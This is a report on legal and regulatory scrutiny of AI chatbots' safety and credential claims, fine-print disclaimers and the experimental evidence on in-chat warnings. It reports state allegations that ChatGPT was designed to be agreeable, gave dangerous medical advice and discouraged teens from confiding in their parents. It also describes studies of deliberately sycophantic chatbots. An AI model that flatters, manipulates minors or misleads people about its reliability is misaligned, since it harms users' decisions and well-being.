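On 14 October 2026, Arizona and seven other states sued OpenAI in their own courts. The cases concern whether the company misrepresented ChatGPT's safety, which is a broader claim than a professional title or an error rate. The Arizona Attorney General's Office announced the state's suit in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. The suit also covers risks to minors (Filips, 2026, *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

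Arkansas has sued OpenAI, accusing it of presenting ChatGPT as safe while knowing of serious risks, including bad medical advice (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). In June, Florida had alleged in the first suit by a state against the company that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as "safe and reliable" while concealing risks (State AG Report, *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

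The FTC's three conditions matter in Arizona because the state's Consumer Fraud Act lets courts use interpretations of Section 5 as a guide. Materiality should be the easiest to meet, since the FTC treats safety claims as material. The meaning of "safe" could be harder to settle. A parent might take it to mean that the chatbot won't encourage self-harm, while a patient might think it covers medical answers. OpenAI could argue that no reasonable person expects a chatbot never to make a dangerous mistake. The states could reply that the company knew about particular dangers and left them out of its reassurances. Courts have yet to decide which argument is stronger.

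According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states also contend that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust, including with dangerous medical advice. On this view, a chatbot's manner can have the same effect as a professional title. The idea has some support from Kapadia and colleagues, who found that an expert style raised people's intention to follow financial advice. But they didn't test friendliness, and a friendly manner is harder to treat as a factual claim that could be false.

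OpenAI replies that it has built protections for different age groups and will keep adding safeguards, but that no system can be perfect. It also wants state policies to apply to the whole industry rather than to one company.

The FTC is also investigating. On the day the eight states sued, it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, whose article *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the investigation began in the summer. According to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and requests documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC also asked for marketing materials, and it plans to make senior executives testify about their products.

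A subpoena demands evidence but does not accuse a company of breaking the law, and this investigation started with safety incidents rather than professional titles. The request for marketing materials could still matter for credential claims, because the FTC could use the advertising and internal documents together to check what evidence a company had when it made a claim, as it did with DoNotPay.

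### Is enforcement too weak or too strict?

The payments in these cases are often small. DoNotPay's $193,000 payment is about what 890 members would have paid for a year at $36 every two months, and a company might reasonably treat it as a business expense. The payments are small partly because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ruled, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the agency could not recover consumers' money through the court procedure it had often used.

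Some cases cost companies more. In January 2025 accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards for people with disabilities. A company that breaks an FTC order can also face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, so the order may deter DoNotPay more than the original payment. States can often seek fines straight away. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, and a further $10,000 for each one that harmed an older or disabled person. At that rate, the basic fines for 1,000 violations would total $10 million.

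Enforcement can also be slow. The State Bar of California, which regulates lawyers there, began investigating DoNotPay in November 2021. Two months later, the company's chief executive promised to stop calling the service the world's first robot lawyer, but the FTC found the phrase still in use in app stores in November 2023. The FTC announced its own case almost a year later. Customers could have signed contracts or missed court deadlines in the meantime.

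The FTC could act on the first day of an advertising campaign, before anyone had followed the product's advice, because a claim only has to be likely to mislead. In practice, there is a delay because someone has to notice the claim and investigate the evidence behind it. The audits that the Center for AI and Digital Policy proposed would move some of that work to before a product's release. They would also add costs for companies that had made no misleading claims.

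Vague praise is also harder to challenge, because much of it counts as puffery, exaggeration that the FTC thinks ordinary consumers don't take seriously. A company that replaces "performs like a lawyer" with "brilliant legal help" leaves regulators less to test. But the FTC rejected a television antenna seller's argument that "electronic miracle" was only puffery, because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made them more credible. Calling an AI product "world-class" next to an invented accuracy figure could have the same effect.

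Regulators could test more of these phrases instead of guessing how people read them. An experiment could show customers the same chatbot with and without the words "brilliant legal help", then record whether they subscribed and whether they followed its wrong answers. If the words changed either decision for a significant minority, it would be hard to argue that nobody took them seriously. But a chatbot that only writes like a lawyer would be difficult to challenge as false advertising, because a writing style isn't a specific claim.

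On the other hand, strict rules could discourage companies from making true and useful claims. A small company might have an excellent legal assistant but no money for a study, and customers who could benefit from it might never find out. Substantiation is also a recurring cost. CyberScoop suggests that Workado will in effect have to repeat its tests whenever it advertises that its software can detect AI text, because new AI models keep appearing. Ferguson had a related concern about licensing rules. If a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised one that did less, he doubted that aggressively enforcing lawyers' monopoly would serve the public.

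Mufarrige answers that misleading claims also hurt honest companies by making it harder for them to reach customers. If every legal chatbot can call itself a lawyer, a company that has paid for careful tests gains little from advertising them. The orders against DoNotPay and Workado also allow performance claims backed by good evidence.

The cost of that evidence depends on the claim. A company could support "98% accurate" with about 150 correct answers in a row, or with a somewhat larger test that included a few mistakes, as long as the test cases resembled what customers would submit. Supporting "fewer than one severe error in 100,000" would take about 300,000 cases. "Performs like a lawyer" may be the most expensive claim to support, because the test would have to cover interviewing clients, spotting deadlines and knowing when to refuse a case. A company that can't afford such a test can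 still make a narrower claim if it is true, such as that its product drafts a demand letter from the customer's answers.

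## Do terms of use and fine print undo a claim?

A company that promotes a chatbot for health or expert work can limit its promises in the terms of use, the contract that people accept by using the product. These limits can reduce reliance only if users read the terms and act on them. A court may enforce the terms even if users do neither.

### What four companies promote and disclaim

The table sets four companies' consumer contracts beside their descriptions of themselves or their products. The contracts are OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and *Service terms* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Google's *Terms of Service* for the United States (2026), and Microsoft's Copilot terms (2025). *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own phrase about ChatGPT Health.

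| Company | Date of terms | What users accept | What the company says elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 January 2026; service terms updated 13 November 2026 | output may be inaccurate and is no "substitute for professional advice"; services are not for "diagnosis or treatment" | ChatGPT Health is "designed for health and wellness" |
| Anthropic | 8 October 2025 | no reliance on any output without independent confirmation | works to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" AI |
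| Google | 30 July 2026 | no warranty of accuracy; no reliance for medical, legal or financial advice unless a service's own terms allow it | offers "useful, reliable services" |
| Microsoft | 24 October 2025 | Copilot can make mistakes, is for "entertainment purposes only" and is not for "important advice" | Copilot is "your personal AI companion" |

A lawyer could reconcile OpenAI's two positions, because explaining a blood test is not the same as diagnosing a disease, but a user with a worrying result may not notice the difference. OpenAI sets limits for professionals too, telling organisations that use ChatGPT for Healthcare not to rely "primarily or solely" on the output in decisions about a patient.

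Anthropic also sells a health product, Claude for Healthcare, and Google sells Vertex AI Search for Healthcare. DeVerna and colleagues describe both as serving clinical organisations, which already work under licensing and malpractice rules, so the contrast with the companies' consumer terms is weaker.

Microsoft's wording attracted the most attention. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot 'entertainment only' while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) contrasted it with marketing that presents Copilot as an indispensable co-worker. The comparison is partly unfair because the $30 subscription is for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the consumer terms generally exclude. But Microsoft agreed the "entertainment" wording needed updating, according to ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*.

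Microsoft had already softened its warning. In an earlier contract, the *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, it told people not to use the service "for advice of any kind". In an August 2026 guide to Copilot, Microsoft (2026) lists answering questions among the intended uses and warns that AI does not replace professional help.

### How many people open the terms?

Very few people read terms of use. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

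At that rate, even perfectly effective terms would barely change average reliance. If users follow 60% of a chatbot's advice, and two in 1,000 open the terms and stop following it altogether, the average falls from 60% to 59.88%.

Showing users the terms on the screen may not help much. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 university students to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Students could skip the privacy policy, and 74% did. They all saw the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, but spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed.

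The terms of use in Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's study said that users' data would be shared with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and that users would hand over a first-born child as payment. The researchers report that 98% of the students in the study missed these clauses.

Students joining an invented website had little at stake, and the software shoppers were not looking for medical or legal advice. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for AI chatbots, so the share of users who read the terms could be higher, but there are reasons to doubt that it is much higher. Google and Microsoft treat people as having agreed to their terms simply by using the service, even without signing in, so a user may never see them. Google admits that it is "tempting to skip" its terms. In a survey that DeVerna and colleagues cite, 65% of US adults who used AI for health advice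 said that wanting quick information was a major reason, and such people seem unlikely to read the terms first.

Even a diligent reader could miss the most relevant sentence, OpenAI's statement about diagnosis and treatment. It is in the ninth of 16 sections of a document separate from OpenAI's main terms.

Bakos and colleagues tested an idea from economics, that a small group of careful buyers can protect everyone else because companies don't want to lose those buyers. They found that too few people read the terms for this to be plausible. Public attention can sometimes protect buyers in a similar way. According to ITPro, users spotted the "entertainment" clause in the Copilot terms, and Microsoft then agreed that the terms needed updating, but the part it agreed to change was the disclaimer. The episode may have made some people more cautious about Copilot, though nobody measured whether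 it did.

### When people do read the disclaimer

Dietary supplements carry a disclaimer close to the claim it limits. A 1994 US law lets manufacturers advertise that a pill "supports the immune system" without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The label must also say that the FDA has not evaluated the statement and that the product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. OpenAI's sentence about medical use has similar wording.

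Dodge and Kaufman (2007) tested this disclaimer in *What Makes Consumers Think Dietary Supplements Are Safe and Effective?* and found that it did not change how safe or effective people thought a supplement was. Kesselheim, Connolly and colleagues (2015) reviewed the wider research and gave their conclusion in their title, *Mandatory Disclaimers on Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate the Intended Issues*. Like the trust ratings in many AI experiments, this evidence is about beliefs rather than decisions.

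One likely reason for the failure is that the disclaimer doesn't contradict the claim. A buyer can believe both the claim about what the pill does and the disclaimer about what the regulator has done. Similarly, even a chatbot that is 98% accurate makes some mistakes, so a user can accept that "output may not always be accurate" without doubting the advertised figure. The chatbot's disclaimer gives no error rate and no way to pick out the wrong answers.

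Anthropic and Microsoft give slightly more useful information. Both warn that an answer can look convincing and still be wrong, and Anthropic adds that detail can make an answer look convincing. This is relevant because Kapadia and colleagues found that people saw less risk in financial advice written in an expert's style. But users still have to work out which detailed answers to doubt.

"Do not rely on this for medical advice" is different because it is an instruction, and users can follow it only if they can get advice elsewhere. DeVerna and colleagues point out that a chatbot may be the only affordable source of medical advice for people without access to health care. Such a person could read and believe all the terms and still follow the chatbot's advice.

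Disclaimers can also mislead people about credentials that are real. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, showed 317 people advertisements for two dentists who offered implants. Only one had credentials in implant dentistry, and the experiment tested a disclaimer that Florida required. People who saw the disclaimer recommended the dentist without the credentials more often. They also drew false and damaging conclusions about the dentist with the credentials.

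Green and Armstrong ran this experiment for a court case about the disclaimer, so its results call for some caution. They also reviewed 18 earlier experiments relevant to mandatory disclaimers. The messages increased confusion in all 18, and were ineffective or harmful in the 15 that examined perceptions, attitudes or decisions.

The dentist experiment matters for AI because a disclaimer that frightens people away from every product would not produce appropriate reliance. If one company had tested its legal assistant carefully and a rival had not, putting "not a substitute for a lawyer" on both products would give customers no reason to prefer the better one. If only the tested product carried the warning, customers might choose the worse one.

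### Fine print and the FTC

Since the FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, fine print helps a company only if it changes what reasonable consumers understand. The agency's 1983 policy statement gives an example involving a kind of credential claim. Litton Industries advertised its microwave ovens with a survey of independent service technicians. It disclosed in fine print that the survey covered only agencies Litton had authorised. The FTC ruled that this disclosure did not correct the headline.

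In the same case, the agency accepted fine print for another qualification, that the technicians serviced Litton and one other brand, because it considered this detail to be of limited relevance. The more a qualification matters to the customer's decision, then, the less a company can depend on small type to convey it. Few qualifications matter more than whether a chatbot can safely replace a doctor, so a company can depend very little on small type to convey that one.

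The FTC explained how to apply these ideas online in *.com Disclosures* (2013), its guidance on digital advertising. Companies must make a necessary disclosure "clear and conspicuous". The FTC considers how close the disclosure is to the claim, how prominent it is, and whether people can avoid seeing it. It also considers whether other parts of the ad distract from the disclosure and whether the intended audience would understand it.

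The guidance tells companies not to leave necessary disclosures to their terms of use. It recommends monitoring how many people click on a disclosure that is behind a link. If a company's customers behaved like the software shoppers, this monitoring would show that about 998 in 1,000 had never seen the text.

Under the guidance, a disclosure may qualify a claim but not contradict it, even if the disclosure is well placed. A company could advertise a chatbot that "explains tenants' rights" and add "California only" beside the claim. It would have a much weaker defense if it advertised a chatbot that "works like a lawyer" and added that nobody should use it in place of a lawyer.

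None of this makes the four companies' promotion unlawful. The FTC would first have to show that a phrase such as "designed for health and wellness" is deceptive. If it did, a sentence in the company's service terms would be little defense.

### Three rulings on false AI statements

Courts hearing individual complaints have treated warnings in different ways. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group.

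The court decided that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could produce false information, and the chatbot had told Riehl that it could not open the link he had given it. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and did not publish it. The court also found that Walters had not shown fault by OpenAI or any damages he could recover, so the company did not win on its warnings alone.

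Unlike most users, Riehl had other information about the lawsuit and a professional reason to check, so the ruling is poor evidence that warnings make ordinary users careful.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the customer did act on a chatbot's answer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought tickets, and Air Canada then refused the refund. Its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

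Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on that page. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, seeing no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The airline also referred to terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but the tribunal did not accept this argument because the airline had not supplied the relevant text. The tribunal did not decide whether a clear contract term would have helped the airline.

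The third ruling concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes one that wrongly presented a publishing house as running subscription scams under changing names. A regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google on 28 May 2026.

According to the published headnotes of the judgment, LG München I (2026) treated AI Overviews as Google's own content, so Google could not use the liability exemptions that European law gives to hosting services and search engines. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) explains that the court distinguished traditional results, which list sources and quote them directly, from overviews, which generate new text only loosely based on their sources.

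Google argued that people can check the sources for themselves, and the court dismissed this. The court's position makes sense because the product's main attraction is saving people from opening the sources. It also makes sense from the publisher's side, since a business can't know who has read a false summary or whether they checked it. Getting a correction can be hard too. According to the English translation of the judgment on PPC Land (2026), when the plaintiffs complained, Google replied that it could not process their complaint and pointed them to an online form. After they filled it in, Google asked for more information.

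The ruling is not final. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

The three cases come from different countries and involve different legal rules and questions, so they don't show a trend. The Georgia court considered what a particular reader could reasonably believe, and warnings are relevant to that. The Munich court considered whose statement it was, and the text is still Google's even if it comes with a warning to readers. In British Columbia, the question was whether the airline had taken reasonable care to be accurate and whether the customer had reasonably relied on what it said. A correct page elsewhere on the site was not enough to defeat either point.

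### How a disclaimer limits liability without changing behaviour

US courts generally enforce online terms if the company gave reasonable notice of them and the user showed agreement, for example by clicking a button. The company doesn't have to prove that the user read them. Microsoft even treats using Copilot as a statement by users that they have "read, understood, and agree to" the terms. A clause can therefore reduce what a company owes almost all its users, although hardly any of them have seen it.

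The contracts can limit what a user recovers to a small amount. Suppose a user pays $20 a month for a year, then follows bad advice and loses $30,000. If these limits hold, the user could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google, whose limits are based on 12 months of fees, or $120 from Anthropic, whose limit is based on six. Someone on a free plan could recover up to $100 from OpenAI or Anthropic and $200 from Google. All three limits apply only as far as the law allows, and Google's does not cover gross negligence.

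Telling users not to rely on the output gives a company a second defence. If a user sues over bad advice, OpenAI can argue that relying on it was unreasonable because the user had agreed not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. That defence is weaker if the company's advertising encouraged people to use the product that way. It also does not work against people who never agreed to the terms. Walters and the German publisher did not sue as users, and a contract with users does not stop the FTC or a state from suing over deceptive advertising.

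The harm itself depends on what the user does. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. He was later hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him or whether it included a warning. A clause making him responsible for checking the answer might have limited a legal claim against OpenAI, but it could have kept him out of hospital only if it had led him to check.

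A company can also change its terms without changing the product. When OpenAI published its rule on tailored legal or medical advice, it said its model's behavior had not changed, Bloomberg Government reported. Someone asking about a lease the next day would have had no reason to notice the new rule.

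## Do warnings in the chat change how much users rely on the answer?

Users can see a warning inside the chat without opening another document, which avoids the main weakness of terms of use. The warning may be a fixed line on the screen, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", a banner above the conversation, or a sentence in the answer itself. Experiments with such warnings have had mixed results. A few suggest that people followed bad advice less often, but in the largest one, the warning slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot and barely changed how much it influenced them.

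### How often do answers contain a warning?

Warnings within answers seem to have become rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, compared models released between 2022 and 2025. They asked each model 500 medical questions, based on common web searches, three times each and looked for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". These appeared in 26.3% of answers from 2022 models, 12.4% from 2023, 7.5% from 2024 and 0.97% from 2025.

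The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2025 figure is an average of four, two of which never gave a disclaimer, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The team also reports a fall from 19.6% to 1.05% for questions about medical images, but the 1.05% figure is inconsistent with its own results for one of the four 2025 models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 26.9% of its answers about mammograms and 68.8% of those about chest X-rays, which would put the 2025 average at around 10%.

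Disclaimers were also less common on topics where a mistake could be more dangerous. Across all years, only 2.5% of answers about medication safety included one, even though someone who asks whether two drugs are safe together might take them right away. The rate was 4.8% for answers about emergencies and 14.1% for answers about symptoms and treatment.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues recorded both in *Curbside Chatbots* (2026). They asked 41 models what they would recommend in 19 mental health cases, and used another AI model to classify the 35,055 answers. A statement that the model was an AI, not a doctor or not qualified appeared in 11% of answers, while 85% recommended seeing a professional. The classifier may have overcounted these recommendations somewhat, since it found them in 85% of a test sample and human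 coders found them in 74%.

The two teams used different questions, models and ways of counting, so the 11% doesn't mean that disclaimers have recovered since 2025. Twenty-one models gave the disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave it in 91%.

The answers also depended on who seemed to be asking. Flathers and colleagues wrote versions of each case in the voice of a clinician, a relative and the patient. Models recommended a professional in 95% of answers to relatives and patients, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians. They gave the disclaimer in 14% of answers to relatives and patients and 6% of answers to clinicians. A patient who writes like a clinician might therefore see fewer warnings.

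A warning can describe the source ("I'm not a doctor") or tell the user what to do ("see a doctor"). Many recent models almost always include the second kind and almost never the first. The cases in the audit ranged from schizophrenia to ordinary stress, so a recommendation that appears in 95% of answers can't do much to help a worried person tell whether their own problem needs a doctor.

Both teams accessed the models through APIs, so their counts leave out any fixed warning that an app displays. App users may still see a warning below an answer that contains none.

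### Reminders to check the answer

The best result for a general warning comes from a 400-person experiment by Bo and colleagues, which measured whether people followed advice when it would help them and rejected it when it wouldn't. Participants answered two difficult reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. After each piece of advice, one group saw a fixed reminder: "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". In the same reminder, they read that the chatbot might not know the full context.

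An estimate can move part of the way towards the advice, so Bo and colleagues analysed the jars using three definitions of following it.

| Task and definition of following | Reminder | Helpful advice followed | Unhelpful advice followed | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: switched to the chatbot's answer | no | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reasoning: switched to the chatbot's answer | yes | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
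| Jars: moved at all towards the advice | no | 91% | 85% | 1.07 |
| Jars: moved at all towards the advice | yes | 91% | 78% | 1.17 |
| Jars: moved more than halfway | no | 80% | 61% | 1.32 |
| Jars: moved more than halfway | yes | 74% | 53% | 1.38 |
| Jars: moved almost all the way | no | 47% | 32% | 1.45 |
| Jars: moved almost all the way | yes | 39% | 21% | 1.91 |

On the reasoning questions, the reminder made people reject more bad advice but not more good advice, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. One likely reason is that participants had chosen the right answer on their own only 36% of the time, so much of the bad advice they rejected would have replaced one wrong answer with another.

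The evidence that the ratio improved is also weak. Bo and colleagues tested three kinds of intervention, each on the reasoning questions and on the three definitions for the jars, which gives 12 comparisons of the ratio. Only the reminder's effect on reasoning was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and 12 comparisons will fairly often produce one such result by chance.

None of the improvements in the ratio for the jars was statistically significant. People who saw the reminder did give the advice less weight overall (p = 0.03), which looks more like general caution than better judgement. When a product is usually right, general caution makes users reject mostly good advice. For example, if 90% of a chatbot's advice is helpful and a warning makes users reject pieces at random, they lose nine helpful pieces for every unhelpful one they avoid.

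The tasks may have produced different results because one is much easier to check. A reasoning question contains everything a careful reader needs to find the flaw in the chatbot's argument. In the photographs of the jars, many of the beans were hidden behind others, so participants had no good way to check an estimate. Bo and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the advice about the jars was longer and more detailed, which may have led some people to accept it as a shortcut and others to ignore it.

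In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, an earlier experiment, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested similar reminders on 199 computer science students. The students first answered a database question on their own, then revised their answers with help from a tutor based on GPT-4. Their marks counted as a bonus towards the course grade, so they had a reason to do well. For half of them, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check its accuracy.

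The question was hard and the tutor often misled students. When they revised their answers, students without reminders lost an average of 0.14 of a mark out of 1, while those with reminders lost 0.05. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Students who saw the reminders also wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words instead of 22, perhaps because they were explaining more or questioning the tutor's answers. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups, so an experiment that measured only trust would have missed any benefit from the reminders.

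*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* reports a randomised trial of the warning ChatGPT itself uses, with 186 fourth-year medical students. In each of three cases, the students chose between two diagnoses, then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the one they had not chosen. One group saw a prominent warning and the other saw none. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on AI errors, reports that the warning did not change how readily the students took the advice.

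The cases were deliberately ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so a student who switched was not necessarily making a mistake. The warning did not weaken ChatGPT's influence, but the trial did not test whether it would help students catch a clear error. The medical students may also have already known that ChatGPT can make mistakes, in which case the warning gave them no new information.

### Warnings about flattery

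People also ask chatbots about quarrels with friends or partners, where there is no agreed correct answer. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied warnings in this setting with 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

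One group saw no banner, and a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human". A third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. The banner stayed on the screen throughout the conversation.

Both warnings about flattery lowered trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the kind of trust. People also rated it as slightly less objective and were less inclined to use it again. But neither warning reliably changed how strongly people believed they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

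The warnings' effects on trust and influence differ less than the paper's title suggests. The two warnings reduced people's belief that they had been right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. They reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11, which was significant. These effects are almost the same size, so the experiment gives little reason to think that only one is real. There is firmer evidence that the warnings had little effect on people's intentions to make amends, at least for the longer warning. It changed those intentions by −0.01 standard deviations, and the confidence interval excludes an improvement of more than 0.09.

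Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through feelings that a warning doesn't change. Participants felt just as understood and cared for with the warnings as without them. They may also have accepted that the chatbot flatters people in general but thought it was right in their own case. The researchers cite a similar finding by Marvel and Ju, whose warning labels did not stop flattering chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions.

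The plain banner had no measurable effect on any outcome. This is unsurprising, since participants presumably knew they were talking to a chatbot. The result doesn't show how the banner would affect someone who thinks a character like "Emilie" is a human psychiatrist.

### Warnings to consult a doctor

Medical disclaimers often mention an alternative to the chatbot. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) tested such a disclaimer with 32 people and four simulated voice assistants. Participants read out questions about medication, such as which headache pill to take alongside a blood thinner, and received advice that could have harmed someone in that situation. After half the answers, the assistant added that its information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor".

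Participants said they would contact a health professional after 19 of the 64 answers with the disclaimer (30%) and 4 of the 64 without it (6%). This effect is much larger than those in the other experiments. But it may overstate what people would actually do, because they had just heard the word "doctor" when the researchers asked, and saying they would make an appointment didn't commit them to making one.

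Bickmore and colleagues also don't report that the disclaimer made people less likely to follow the harmful advice, which participants said they would do in 54 of the 128 cases. Garbled repetition of the question did make them less likely to follow it. The assistants repeated each question before answering, and people said they would follow the advice in 33 of the 64 cases where the repetition was correct and 21 of the 64 where it was garbled. Evidence that the assistant had misheard their question seems to have discouraged people more than the standard sentence about doctors did.

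Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found no consistent link between disclaimers and whether people said they would seek a second opinion. They asked 115 people to judge 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Seven of the chatbot's answers included a disclaimer. For these seven answers, the share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50.4% to 88.7%. Most people also said they would seek one after most of the answers without a disclaimer.

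The study's design makes it hard to separate the effect of the disclaimer from the effect of the advice. The 50.4% figure is for an accurate answer about a rash. The 88.7% figure is for an answer that dismissed heartburn as never dangerous, which 76.5% of participants disagreed was accurate. Participants might well have wanted a second opinion on that answer with or without the disclaimer. An experiment could settle this by showing the same answer to different people, with and without a disclaimer, but Denecke and Gabarron varied accuracy, tone and disclaimers in combinations that don't allow this comparison. The disclaimers also differed in wording, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order.

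### Why do the results differ?

A warning can fail at several points. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three outcomes that experiments often treat as one: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether it still affects their decision. Someone can doubt an answer and follow it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which interventions about AI sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

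This helps to explain why the reasoning questions gave the best result. Participants who doubted an answer could reach a better decision without leaving the page. In the quarrels, the friend or partner on the other side was best placed to correct the chatbot but was not in the conversation. Similarly, a patient told to "check important info" about a diagnosis may need a doctor to do so.

A warning to see a doctor gives users a simple action to take in place of a difficult judgement about whether the answer is right. That may be why it changed people's plans so strongly in Bickmore and colleagues' experiment. But a chatbot that gives the same instruction about every rash will send many people to appointments they don't need.

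The experiments also measured different things. The two medical studies with members of the public asked them what they would do in imaginary situations. The experiments on reasoning and coursework recorded the answers people gave, and their effects were smaller and less certain. Ibrahim and colleagues used real conflicts but asked about intentions, so nobody knows how many participants went on to apologise. The way researchers measured reliance may therefore explain the drop from 30% to more modest effects as much as the warnings do.

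Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects of those they reviewed, which fits these results. A weak effect could still be useful if the warning reduces bad decisions more than good ones. Only Bo and colleagues' main experiment measured both, and it found this pattern on one of its two tasks.

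### Do disclaimers make a chatbot seem more honest?

Some writers argue that disclaimers backfire because a chatbot that admits its limits seems honest and self-aware, which makes people trust it more. This is plausible, since people often give professionals credit for admitting they are unsure.

There is little direct evidence that warnings in the chat change how much users rely on the answer. In Bickmore and colleagues' interviews, one participant liked the disclaimer because "real companies always have a disclaimer", but another found the advice more credible without it, and a third dismissed it as the company protecting itself. When participants chose which assistant they would use again, 17 of the 32 picked one with a disclaimer, about what one would expect if disclaimers made no difference.

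Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, makes the strongest version of the claim, describing a "transparency paradox" in which AI disclaimers increased confidence. In the survey, 52 people rated short texts about finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer and some without. The support for the paradox is a few written comments, including one from a person who felt that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. Todkar compares trust ratings by subject and by persuasive wording, but reports no comparison of trust with and without a disclaimer, which would test the paradox.

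The survey also asked people how much the disclaimer had influenced them, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average ratings were between 3.23 and 3.40 among people who had seen one, depending on its position, and 3.12 among those who had seen none. These ratings probably don't measure the disclaimer's influence very well, since people who hadn't seen one still reported being moderately influenced by it.

The larger randomised experiments don't suggest that disclaimers generally increase trust. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the explicit warnings reduced trust and the plain banner left it about the same. The tutor's reminders did not significantly change students' trust, and the reminder about the jars reduced the weight people gave to the advice. Some people may well react as the theory predicts, but their reactions don't seem strong or common enough to raise trust overall.

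A more realistic worry is that a warning has no effect, yet companies and lawmakers think they have protected people. Ibrahim and colleagues raise this concern about proposed laws that would require warning labels on chatbots. This could happen even if warnings don't make users trust the chatbot more.

### Warnings next to a credential claim

Testing whether a warning cancels the effect of calling a product an "AI doctor" requires four groups, who see the same advice with the title, the warning, both or neither. None of the experiments described here both used this design and recorded whether people followed good and bad advice.

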